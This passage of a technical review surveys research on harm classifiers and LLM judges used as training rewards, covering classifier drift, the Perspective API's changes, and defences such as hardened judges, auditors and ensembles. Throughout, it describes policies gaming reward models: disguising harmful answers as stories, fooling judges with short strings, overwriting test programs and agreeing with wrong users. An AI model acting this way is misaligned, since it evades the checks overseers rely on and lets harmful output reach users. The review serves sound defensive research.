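Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated responses to 2,000 prompts. In the matched comparison, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. These ratings are the best evidence that the gains weren't just a product of automatic grading. But they don't isolate the effect of the graded penalty, because the two models also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning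 began.

The paper's main text gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the safety grader used as a reward. A graded score reduces the effect of small grading mistakes, because overrating a response by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to its reward instead of turning a failure into a pass. A graded score does not help when the grader gives full marks to a harmful response.

### Rewarding distance from the threshold

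Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a chatbot to avoid its own output filter pushes its responses to just below the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards responses that the classifier scores with confidence in either direction. If t is the classifier's probability of harm and u is a helpfulness score, the reward is

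r = u + |t − 0.5|

The second term adds 0.48 to a response's reward whether t is 0.02 or 0.98. Rewarding an obviously harmful response makes sense only if the filter will catch it, so a model trained this way could be dangerous to release without the filter.

The argument assumes that harm becomes more likely as t rises. If so, showing a response is most valuable at low t, blocking it is most valuable at high t, and the system does worst at the threshold. A classifier that is confidently wrong breaks this assumption. A harmful story with t = 0.02 earns almost the maximum reward, and guard models make many of their mistakes with high confidence. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could encourage such responses.

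Researchers trained four models with Boundary Guidance, using Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, and had GPT-4.1 grade what users would see after filtering. Compared with the same models without this training, behind the same filter, average harm scores fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B, while helpfulness changed little or improved. These results show that training helped, but not that Boundary Guidance is better than simply training the policy to avoid flags. Each result also comes from a single training run.

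Their tests without the helpfulness score are more informative about over-refusal. The three larger models stayed about as helpful overall as before. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 on a four-point scale. The classifier and the reward formula were the same for all four, so false alarms alone can't explain the smallest model's drop. The researchers suspect it wasn't capable enough to optimise the reward except by refusing.

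Changing the classifier also made a capable policy much less helpful. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7B model with ShieldGemma 2B instead of Llama Guard 2, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The drop is consistent with false alarms, but they didn't measure the classifiers' error rates on the model's responses.

In another experiment, models were rewarded for giving more harmful answers to harmful prompts, on the theory that the filter would block these more easily. Harm after filtering went up for three of the four models. The models became more likely to write harmful responses, and the filter didn't catch all of them.

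### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026) observe in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning often does little to settle whether a request is harmful. They scored reasoning and answers from four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning rarely explored anything harmful, and when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. They suggest that a model could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably if it learned to think a harmful request through without then giving a harmful answer.

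Qwen's guard-only reward requires safe reasoning. Kim and Kumar do the opposite on harmful prompts and use OpenAI's moderation classifier for both parts:

reward for reasoning = harm score of the reasoning, capped at 0.3

reward for answer = 1 − harm score of the answer

On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for helpfulness alone.

The first attempt added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers quickly became about as safe as they could get, so further training made the reasoning more harmful instead. Harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, and the answers to those became less helpful. The next attempt trained only on responses whose answers could still become safer. The reasoning then became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together and a single total couldn't separate them.

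The version that worked calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so each reward affected only the tokens in its own part. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless but alarming-looking prompts. The same starting model scored 0.892 after ordinary training on answer safety with the same data.

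That measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, which slightly favours models whose rates are unequal. A model with rates of 100% and 80% scores 0.906, while one with 90% on both scores 0.900. Kim and Kumar also averaged the weights of four training runs to produce each model, so the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

A second test replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model and checked whether the answer was still safe. On one set of prompts, SEAR scored 0.901, compared with 0.869 for ordinary training and 0.894 for the version that added the rewards together. The moderation classifier that supplied the reward also graded this test, so some of SEAR's small advantage may come from harmful answers that the classifier misses.

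The baseline for these comparisons already had a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, so the gain suggests that this reward had not removed all the over-refusal. But the method deliberately produces harmful reasoning. A developer who shows users the model's reasoning, or lets them extract it, would be releasing text that the model was rewarded for making harmful.

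## Classifier accuracy that changes over time

The error rates a developer measures for a classifier before training may no longer hold a few hundred updates later. There are two possible reasons. One is policy-induced shift, where training has changed the responses the classifier scores. The other is classifier change, where someone has retrained or replaced the classifier, or edited the definition of harm in its prompt.

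These problems need different remedies. Restoring an earlier version of the classifier fixes an unwanted update, but it doesn't help when the policy's responses have changed. Labeling the policy's latest responses helps in that case, though it doesn't show why last month's flag rate was different.

A developer can check whether the classifier has changed by storing a batch of old responses and rescoring them. A fixed classifier gives them the same scores no matter how much the policy has changed.

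### Why more of the old data doesn't help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the usual procedure, in which a reward model is trained on labelled responses from the starting policy. With more data, the model's parameters get closer to those with the lowest average error on that policy's responses. But the policy gradient is an average over the *current* policy's responses, for which different parameters would usually be better. Even unlimited labels from the starting policy therefore lead to the wrong parameters, and in general to a biased gradient.

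The argument applies only if the reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both old and new responses. A real classifier can't match human judgement on every response, so training favours accuracy on the responses that are common in its training data.

Suppose a crude classifier recognises stories but can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones, so it gives every story the same score. If 5% of the starting policy's stories are harmful, the best score is 0.05, and labelling more of those stories wouldn't change it. If training then raises the harmful share to 60%, the best score becomes 0.60, but the classifier still gives 0.05. With a reward of 1 minus the score, each story earns 0.95 when it should earn 0.40. If other responses earn 0.80 on average, the update makes stories more common when it should make them rarer.

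### Reweighting the old labels

Some of the old responses resemble what the policy writes now, and importance weighting makes those count for more when the reward model is retrained. Ackermann and colleagues use comparisons, so each training example is a pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, with the weight

w = [ π_now(y₁ | x) × π_now(y₂ | x) ] ÷ [ π_start(y₁ | x) × π_start(y₂ | x) ]

For a classifier trained on single labelled responses, the weight would be the same ratio, computed for one response. Suppose the old data contains 1,000 stories, of which 50 are harmful. The current policy is 12 times as likely as the starting policy to write each harmful story, and 0.42 times as likely to write each harmless one. After weighting, which requires no new labels, the harmful stories count as 600 and the harmless ones as 399, so the best score for a story is 0.60.

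The full method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the starting policy.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 responses.
3. Calculate the weight of every stored pair under the current policy, and train a new reward model on the same labels with those weights.
4. Continue training the policy against the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, since that is where the new reward model should be most accurate.
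5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 if there is time for another stage.

The weights go out of date after every update, but retraining the reward model that often would be far too slow.

In the main experiments, a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. It labelled the training pairs and also judged the finished policies. The table shows how often it preferred a policy's response to a reference answer:

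| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs and the others are single runs. Training in three stages took 19% longer than ordinary training. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements.

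It's less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. If one pair's raw weight is a trillion times another's, this reduces the difference to about 3%. The new reward model therefore learns from almost the same data as the old one. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, shrink the differences less, but they gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, compared with 74.4% for 0.001.

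In a separate test, moving the KL penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full three-stage method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require a new reward model. The rest could come from the weights, or from the retrained reward model making somewhat different mistakes. A run that retrained with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

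The method has further problems with harm classifiers. It needs the probability that the starting policy gave to each labelled response, but guard models such as Qwen3Guard learn from text from many different models, so developers often won't have those probabilities. Weighting also can't supply examples that the old data lacks. If the data contains no harmful stories, the classifier won't learn to recognise them however the data is weighted.

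Even when the training data includes rare examples, learning from them takes many labels. The theoretical bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. A largest weight of 12, as in the story example, therefore requires roughly 144 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 to keep the same bound. Ackermann and colleagues tested summaries and general chat, not harm.

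### Retraining on new labels

The more obvious remedy is to label the current policy's responses and retrain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a small policy (410 million parameters). In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people. They trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, then trained the policy again. Most of the results cover eight runs.

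They compared keeping all the labels, keeping only the latest round, and sampling a fixed number from all rounds. Keeping everything worked best, partly because it provided four times as much data by the fourth round. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number, so labels for recent responses seem to be more useful than labels for old ones.

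A developer who has trained several reward models could also combine them. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights was little better than using the newest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the data. This may help a developer who has the old classifiers but no longer has the labels.

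Where Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy each round had a large effect. Going back to the starting model was the most reliable option. When they continued from the latest policy, it had often already exploited an earlier reward model, and better reward models in later rounds did not correct this. Restarting from a point partway between the old and new policies helped but did not fix the worst runs. For harm training, this suggests that a developer who finds a policy disguising harmful answers as stories should discard that policy as well as retrain the classifier.

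The gains became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The whole procedure used labels for 4,000 prompts. Human labels are less consistent than a reward model's, so the procedure would probably need more of them.

Safe RLHF did something similar for harm, collecting new human labels and training a new cost model in each of three rounds. The cost model was less accurate in the later rounds, possibly because the policy's responses had become harder to judge, but the prompts may also have become harder.

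### Adapting without new labels

Two other methods try to keep a reward model up to date using only the policy's unlabelled responses.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method called DIAL. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from it. DIAL adds a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of old and new responses, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The reward model is trained to reduce that distance while still ranking the old labelled pairs correctly. If this works, a new response ends up near old responses of similar quality, and the old labels apply to it.

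The paper tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on 227 XSTest prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, the policy wrote one new response to each prompt, and the reward model adapted to those responses. A larger model then judged whether the policy had correctly complied or refused. Across three runs, policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact numbers.

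This is a rare test of policy-induced shift on safety prompts, and it needed no new labels. But it measured whether the policy chose correctly between answering and refusing, not whether DIAL helps a classifier find harm inside an answer.

Aligning the embeddings is also likely to cause errors when harm becomes rarer, which is the purpose of safety training. Suppose half of the old responses are harmful but only 5% of the new ones are. The two sets of embeddings can match perfectly only if 45% of the new responses, all of them harmless, end up among the old harmful ones. The adapted classifier would then raise many false alarms. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related weakness: the model can use a shortcut to align the two sets without learning what makes a response good.

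DIAL looks more promising when labels are scarce but the responses haven't changed. On a set of safety comparisons, a reward model trained on ten labelled examples averaged 84.5% accuracy. Adding 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same source raised this to 92.0%. A developer could use DIAL to supplement a small batch of fresh labels, because the labelled and unlabelled responses would then come from the same policy.

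Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, pair a response from before a policy update with one from after it, assume the newer one is better, and retrain the reward model on those pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a general chat test, the resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated preference training without reward model updates.

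Assuming that newer responses are better could seriously damage a harm classifier. If the policy has learned to hide harmful answers in stories, the newer response is worse, and retraining would teach the classifier to prefer it. Shi and colleagues discard a pair when the current reward model strongly prefers the older response, but a classifier that misses the harm in the story won't have that preference, so the pair will stay in the training data.

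### A judge that stayed accurate

These methods all respond to a loss of accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy a judge typically loses. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this loss on every response in a training run.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using a 26-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it. They never gave the judge the correct answers, but they used an answer key to record whether each of the 25,600 responses that Qwen3-1.7B wrote over 100 training steps was correct.

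The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the reward should have risen relative to true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on a separate test, MATH500, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the answer key supplied the reward.

This is good evidence that policy-induced shift isn't inevitable. Zhang's experiment with incomplete code tests found similar stability. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the policy may have learned to exploit the judge, which was smaller than the policy. A judge much larger than the policy may be harder to exploit. 100 steps may also be too few for a small policy to find a weakness, and Agnihotri and Kapoor did only one run with each reward.

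The judge did become unreliable in a second run, where the researchers used only problems that the untrained policy usually got wrong. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so the policy didn't seem to be exploiting it. The researchers instead blame the calibration data, which mixed easy and hard problems.

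The same problem could arise in harm training even if the prompts stay the same, because a calibrated probability depends on how common harm is. Suppose a classifier is calibrated when 30% of responses are harmful, so half of responses that score 0.5 are harmful. If training reduces the harm rate to 3%, and the classifier is still as good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, only about 7% of responses that score 0.5 will be harmful. The average score then overstates the amount of harm, and a limit on the average score becomes stricter than the developer intended.

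An answer key made it easy to check 25,600 responses. Nobody could check that many for harm so easily, but checking the average score takes far fewer labels. The judge's typical error on a single response in the first run was about 0.28, so a random sample of 300 labelled responses would estimate the gap between the average score and the true average to within about three percentage points. The sample would be less useful for detecting rare missed harms, which can increase a lot without moving the average much.

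### The Perspective API

The Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used in the detoxification research of 2021, provides the clearest record of a classifier changing. Google's Jigsaw unit runs it as an online service, so users send text and receive scores but never have a copy of the model.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts that researchers had first scored by September 2020. In the February 2023 scores, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

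Changes like this can make a method look better than it is. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had been published only months before the study. Its score for worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs. A researcher who compared a new method's current scores with UDDIA's published ones could have reported a large improvement that came entirely from the change in the classifier.

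They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that keeps adding models. HELM was about six months old, but the share of outputs counted as toxic had changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving users a way to keep using an old version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce all of them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. The service closes on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to check its scores by running it again. To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

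Other services carry the same risk. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. A developer can keep using the same copy of an open-weight guard model, but its verdicts may also depend on a prompt that defines harm, and people don't always track changes to prompts.

### What a new version does to a training run

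None of this research tested a classifier that changed during a training run, but the formulas for the flag rate show what would happen.

Suppose a developer limits the flag rate to 5%, using a classifier with α = 4% and β = 20%. The policy is at the limit, and 1.3% of its responses are harmful. The service then replaces the classifier with a more lenient or a stricter version:

| Version | α | β | Flag rate straight after the change | True harm once 5% of responses are flagged |
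|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 20% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| More lenient | 2% | 40% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Stricter | 6% | 10% | 7.1% | not possible |

The lenient version immediately lowers the flag rate to 2.8%, which looks like progress on a chart even though the policy hasn't changed. Because this rate is well under the limit, λ falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness. The policy can then become four times as harmful before it reaches the limit again. Policy-induced shift can also hide extra harm behind a 5% limit, but it usually develops gradually, whereas a new classifier version takes effect at once.

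With the stricter version, even a harmless policy breaks the limit, so λ keeps rising.

A developer who still has the old version of the classifier can correct the limit by running both versions on the same recent responses. If the old version flags 5.0% and the lenient one flags 2.8%, a new limit of 2.8% keeps true harm at the same level. This correction works only for the current policy, because the difference between the two versions' flag rates may change as the policy's responses change.

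Some changes to a classifier matter when its score is used as a limit but not when it is used as a reward. If a new version adds 0.1 to every harm score, GRPO's advantages stay the same, but a limit on the average score becomes 0.1 stricter.

If the developer has changed the definition of harm, the old human labels may be wrong as well. The developer would then have to relabel the affected examples before judging whether the new classifier is more accurate.

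### Monitoring and stopping rules

The simplest protection against classifier change is to use the same version throughout a run, which means storing the classifier's weights along with its prompt, threshold and definition of harm. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using models with clear version numbers and archiving scores with the date and settings. Their position paper doesn't test this advice, but scores from a stored model are clearly easier to reproduce than scores from a service that has shut down.

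Keeping a classifier version fixed preserves its errors, which a policy can keep exploiting. Some developers will also have to use an online service. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores change. They didn't test this proposal, but their own rescoring suggests that it would have caught the changes to Perspective.

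A developer could do the same at regular intervals during training, and the set needn't be large. If an update changes 1% of verdicts on responses like those in the set, 300 stored responses have a 95% chance of including at least one changed verdict. LLM judges are harder to monitor because, as Weng and colleagues found, they don't always give the same verdict when they judge the same response again. A developer would first need to measure this variation, then look for larger changes. Human labels on the stored responses would help show whether a new version is better or worse.

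However, testing on the stored set can't detect policy-induced shift, because the stored responses never change. To detect it, people have to label new responses from the current policy, including some that the classifier passed.

Suppose 1% of the responses that the classifier passes are harmful at the start of training, and the developer wants to stop training if this reaches 5%. At each check, people label 300 of the passed responses, chosen at random. They should find about three harmful ones if the rate is still 1%, and about 15 if it has reached 5%. If the developer stops at nine or more, each check has a 0.4% chance of stopping a run that is still at 1%, or about 4% over ten checks, and about a 96% chance of stopping one that has reached 5%. Ten checks would take 3,000 labels. These chances depend on the labels being correct, and the checks could easily miss a smaller rise, such as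 from 1% to 2%.

Nobody appears to have tested a rule like this in a training run with a harm classifier. Shi and colleagues do stop training when a new policy no longer beats the previous one by a large enough margin. But they compare the policies using their own reward model, so a policy that scores well by exploiting that model's errors would pass.

Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining the reward model more often than every 100,000 responses made the final policies worse. They suspect this happened because their training algorithm has to relearn its estimates of future reward after each change. GRPO doesn't use such estimates, so frequent retraining might do less harm with GRPO. A developer who retrains after a failed check should also measure the new classifier's α and β before setting another flag limit, because the old limit was based on the old classifier's error rates.

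## Outputs that fool the classifier, and defences tested against them

An outside attacker can deliberately write text that fools a harm classifier, and the policy itself can produce such text without intent to deceive.

Eiras and colleagues edited their 50 harmful responses to mislead the classifiers but left the harmful content in place. After one type of edit, WildGuard missed all 50, compared with one before. The same edit raised Llama Guard 3's miss rate from 4% to 28% and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 90%.

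A policy finds the classifier's mistakes by trial and error. In some training runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), LLM judges without an answer key accepted more and more of the policy's mathematics answers while the policy's accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

Whether flags earn or lose reward affects which kind of classifier error a policy learns to trigger. *PROBE* (2026) describes an auditing model that learns to catch AI agents breaking their rules, with a reward based partly on an LLM judge's flags. For one rule, the number of flagged violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them. The judge often raised false alarms. In a sample covering four rules, it flagged 121 of the 165 cases that people considered acceptable. Because flags earned reward, the auditing model learned to trigger these false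 alarms. A policy that loses reward for flags instead has an incentive to produce harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

A classifier that resists attacks may still fail in training, and the reverse is also possible. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for short strings that judges grading mathematics would accept in place of a correct answer. On the MATH dataset, at least one of these strings fooled Omni-Judge on 99% of questions, but none fooled General-Verifier.

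The results reversed in training. The policy never happened to write the strings that fool Omni-Judge. With General-Verifier, all five training runs collapsed, and the judge wrongly accepted about half of the policy's responses. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, the judge generated one itself and accepted it.

### Blocking known errors

The simplest defence is to write a rule against each trick that fools the classifier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried this in mathematics training with 14 known tricks. Their small policy almost never used the tricks, so they fine-tuned it to use each one occasionally. They then repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one trick.

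In two runs, the rule blocked the trick the judge accepted most often. This didn't help, because the policy was exploiting a different trick that it wrote more often. In the other two, the rule blocked the trick the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

Li and colleagues instead hardened the judge, Qwen3-30B, by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples before it supplied any rewards. Half were correct answers it should accept, and the rest were responses it should reject, including strings from the search and realistic wrong answers. They then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, ten times with each version of the judge. Each run produced 8,000 responses.

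| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted responses per run, mean | 655 | 42 |
| Wrongly accepted responses per run, median | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with at least 200 wrongly accepted responses | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy's true accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The fall in the average from 655 to 42 exaggerates the typical benefit, because a few very bad runs raised the first figure. The median fell by about three quarters. On a second mathematics dataset, the median fell from 86 to 17, and the number of runs with at least 200 wrongly accepted responses fell from three to zero. The counts are approximate because the researchers used a simple text match to decide whether an answer was correct.

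Hardening also reduced an error that the researchers had not targeted. Of the responses that the original judge wrongly accepted, 88% were empty. The hardened judge rejected nearly all empty responses, although its training had concentrated on other strings.

Gupta and Joshi point out that a fresh search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two other models and collected 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the hardened judges on 8.75% to 31% of questions, depending on the judge and the hardening method, and on 10.25% for the judge in the table. These are worst-case figures, because a question counts as a failure if any one of the thousands of strings works. When the researchers searched on two of the hardened judges directly, they found no string that worked.

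The variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. Training Omni-Judge on all 265 strings stopped those strings from working, but strings from other model families still fooled it on 32% of questions, compared with 30% before. Most of the strings were of two kinds, and giving equal weight to each of nine kinds reduced the 32% to 10%. A developer hardening a harm classifier would similarly need to include harmful outputs disguised in many different ways, as well as genuine refusals among the harmless examples, or the classifier might learn to flag every apology.

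Li and colleagues did not test harmful content. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

### Training a detector against a model that searches for errors

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find errors in a reward model and another to recognise them. The reward model stays fixed.

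The first model, the Hacker, is a language model that tries to earn high scores from the reward model. The second, the Auditor, is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. It outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

R + a × log A − KL penalty

where R is the reward model's score and a is a weight. log A is close to zero when the Auditor rates a response as genuine, and strongly negative when it doesn't. The Hacker therefore has to look for errors that the Auditor doesn't yet recognise, and its outputs become new training examples for the Auditor.

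Some of the Hacker's high-scoring outputs are simply good responses. To choose the ones that probably exploit an error, the method calculates

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the output's score exceeds that of the response people preferred. C uses activations to measure whether the output differs from a rejected response in the same way that the preferred one does. S is high when the output scores unusually well and its activations differ from those of the rejected response in an unusual way.

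In a second stage, a new policy trains with the reward

R × A^γ

where γ controls how strongly a low A reduces the reward. In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, the reward model's average scores were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a typical genuine response would keep a reward of 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, while a typical exploitative one would get 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04.

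Beigi and colleagues tested the method in training on three problems: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing overlong summaries, and passing coding tests by cheating. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Agrees with wrong users | Summary length (tokens) | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
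| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor's policy was also almost as helpful as the one trained with the ordinary reward, and slightly better at coding.

The researchers argue that the Auditor beats retraining because it checks responses throughout training, whereas retraining happens only once. But the Auditor doesn't change during the second stage either. A more likely explanation is that the reward model's activations contain information that its final score leaves out. A policy could still learn to fool both the reward model and the Auditor, and the 18.4% cheating rate is well above the starting rate of 3.8%.

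Detection also transferred poorly between different kinds of problems. An Auditor trained on responses that agreed with users who were wrong scored a genuine coding response above a cheating one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An Auditor that had learned to spot harmful stories might similarly miss harmful answers that open with an apology.

None of these tests involved harm, and the method might need changes to work on harmful outputs. Reward models trained for safety tend to prefer refusals, so a harmful answer with a refusal sentence attached could have a high C. Its S would then be low, and it might never be shown to the Auditor as an example of an error. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this kind. In their tests, selecting examples by G alone increased cheating only slightly, from 18.4% to 21.7%.

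The scale of the reward matters too. In the Qwen team's mixed reward, a refusal earns at most −5. If a harmful answer that the classifier missed earned 3 and the Auditor gave it an A of 0.21, its adjusted reward would be 0.13, still far more than the refusal earns. To make the refusal score higher, a developer would have to shift the rewards first, or subtract a penalty for low values of A instead of multiplying.

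Gupta and Joshi describe a related method that reads the policy's activations instead of the reward model's. It looks for a pattern associated with taking shortcuts and reduces the advantage of responses that show it strongly. In one coding experiment, where the model could overwrite the program that tested its code, the method cut cheating from 99.9% of responses to 24.9%. The share of problems the model solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

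### Averages, worst cases and uncertainty penalties

Another defence is to score each response with several classifiers, called an ensemble, so that a policy has to fool more than one of them. With K classifiers giving scores R₁ to R_K, where higher means safer, the usual ways to combine them are

mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

worst case: the lowest of R₁ to R_K

mean with an uncertainty penalty: R̄ − c × variance of the scores

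The weight c sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. Suppose ten classifiers score three responses, and c = 1:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | ten of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmful story that two classifiers catch | eight of 1, two of 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Harmful story that none catch | ten of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

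The mean ranks the first story above the harmless answer, while the other two rules rank it below. All three give the second story the highest reward.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can give more weight to the lower scores, but pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. The lowest value that the adversary can reach, with the cost included, is

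effective reward = −κ × log( average of exp(−Rᵢ / κ) )

A larger κ penalises the adversary more for changing the weights. The result approaches the mean when κ is very large and the worst case when κ is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus variance / (2κ), which is the uncertainty penalty with c = 1/(2κ).

Hahami and colleagues use the same κ for the KL penalty on the policy, so c needs no separate tuning, though they note that the penalty could use a different value. The bell-curve version can be badly wrong when κ is small. For the story that two classifiers catch, κ = 0.1 gives an effective reward of 0.16 by the full formula but −0.09 by the bell-curve version, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

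The argument is purely theoretical, and the researchers stress that the penalty depends on how well the uncertainty is estimated. With five classifiers, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, even if the scores follow a bell curve. The adversary is also limited to reweighting the scores the classifiers have given, so if all ten score a harmful story as 1, every set of weights gives 1.

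Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use uncertainty to adjust the KL penalty instead of the reward. Their policy maximises the average of

R̄ − σ² × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where σ² is the variance of the scores for response y. Making a response more likely costs more when the reward models disagree about it. They illustrate this with three possible responses, where the worst one has the least certain score. Ordinary optimisation has a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, compared with 0.15% when the method takes uncertainty into account.

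Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward. The true reward varied less among policies trained with their method, as the theory predicts. The experiments covered general preferences and aesthetic ratings, not harm.

The theory behind this method assumes that reward errors are independent and average to zero. If several harm classifiers share an error, the method could make things worse. When they all give a harmful story the same score, σ² is zero, so the method does not restrain the policy from writing more such stories.

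### When every classifier makes the same mistake

Each classifier's score can be split into three parts:

Rᵢ = true value + shared error + own error

Averaging the scores of many classifiers removes the errors specific to each one, but not an error they all share. The variance of the scores doesn't reveal a shared error, because an error that shifts every score equally leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives this limit for LLM judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with n unbiased reward models, the gap to the best achievable policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that is best under the biased reward.

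Suppose five classifiers each miss 20% of harmful responses and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. A developer penalises a response if any of the five flags it. If their errors are independent, all five will miss only 0.03% of harmful responses, but at least one will flag 23% of harmless responses. Now suppose all five miss the same 10% of harmful responses, because they are written as stories, and err independently on the rest. Each classifier still misses 20%, but together they miss 10%. Adding more classifiers with the same weakness can't lower that figure, and it causes more false alarms.

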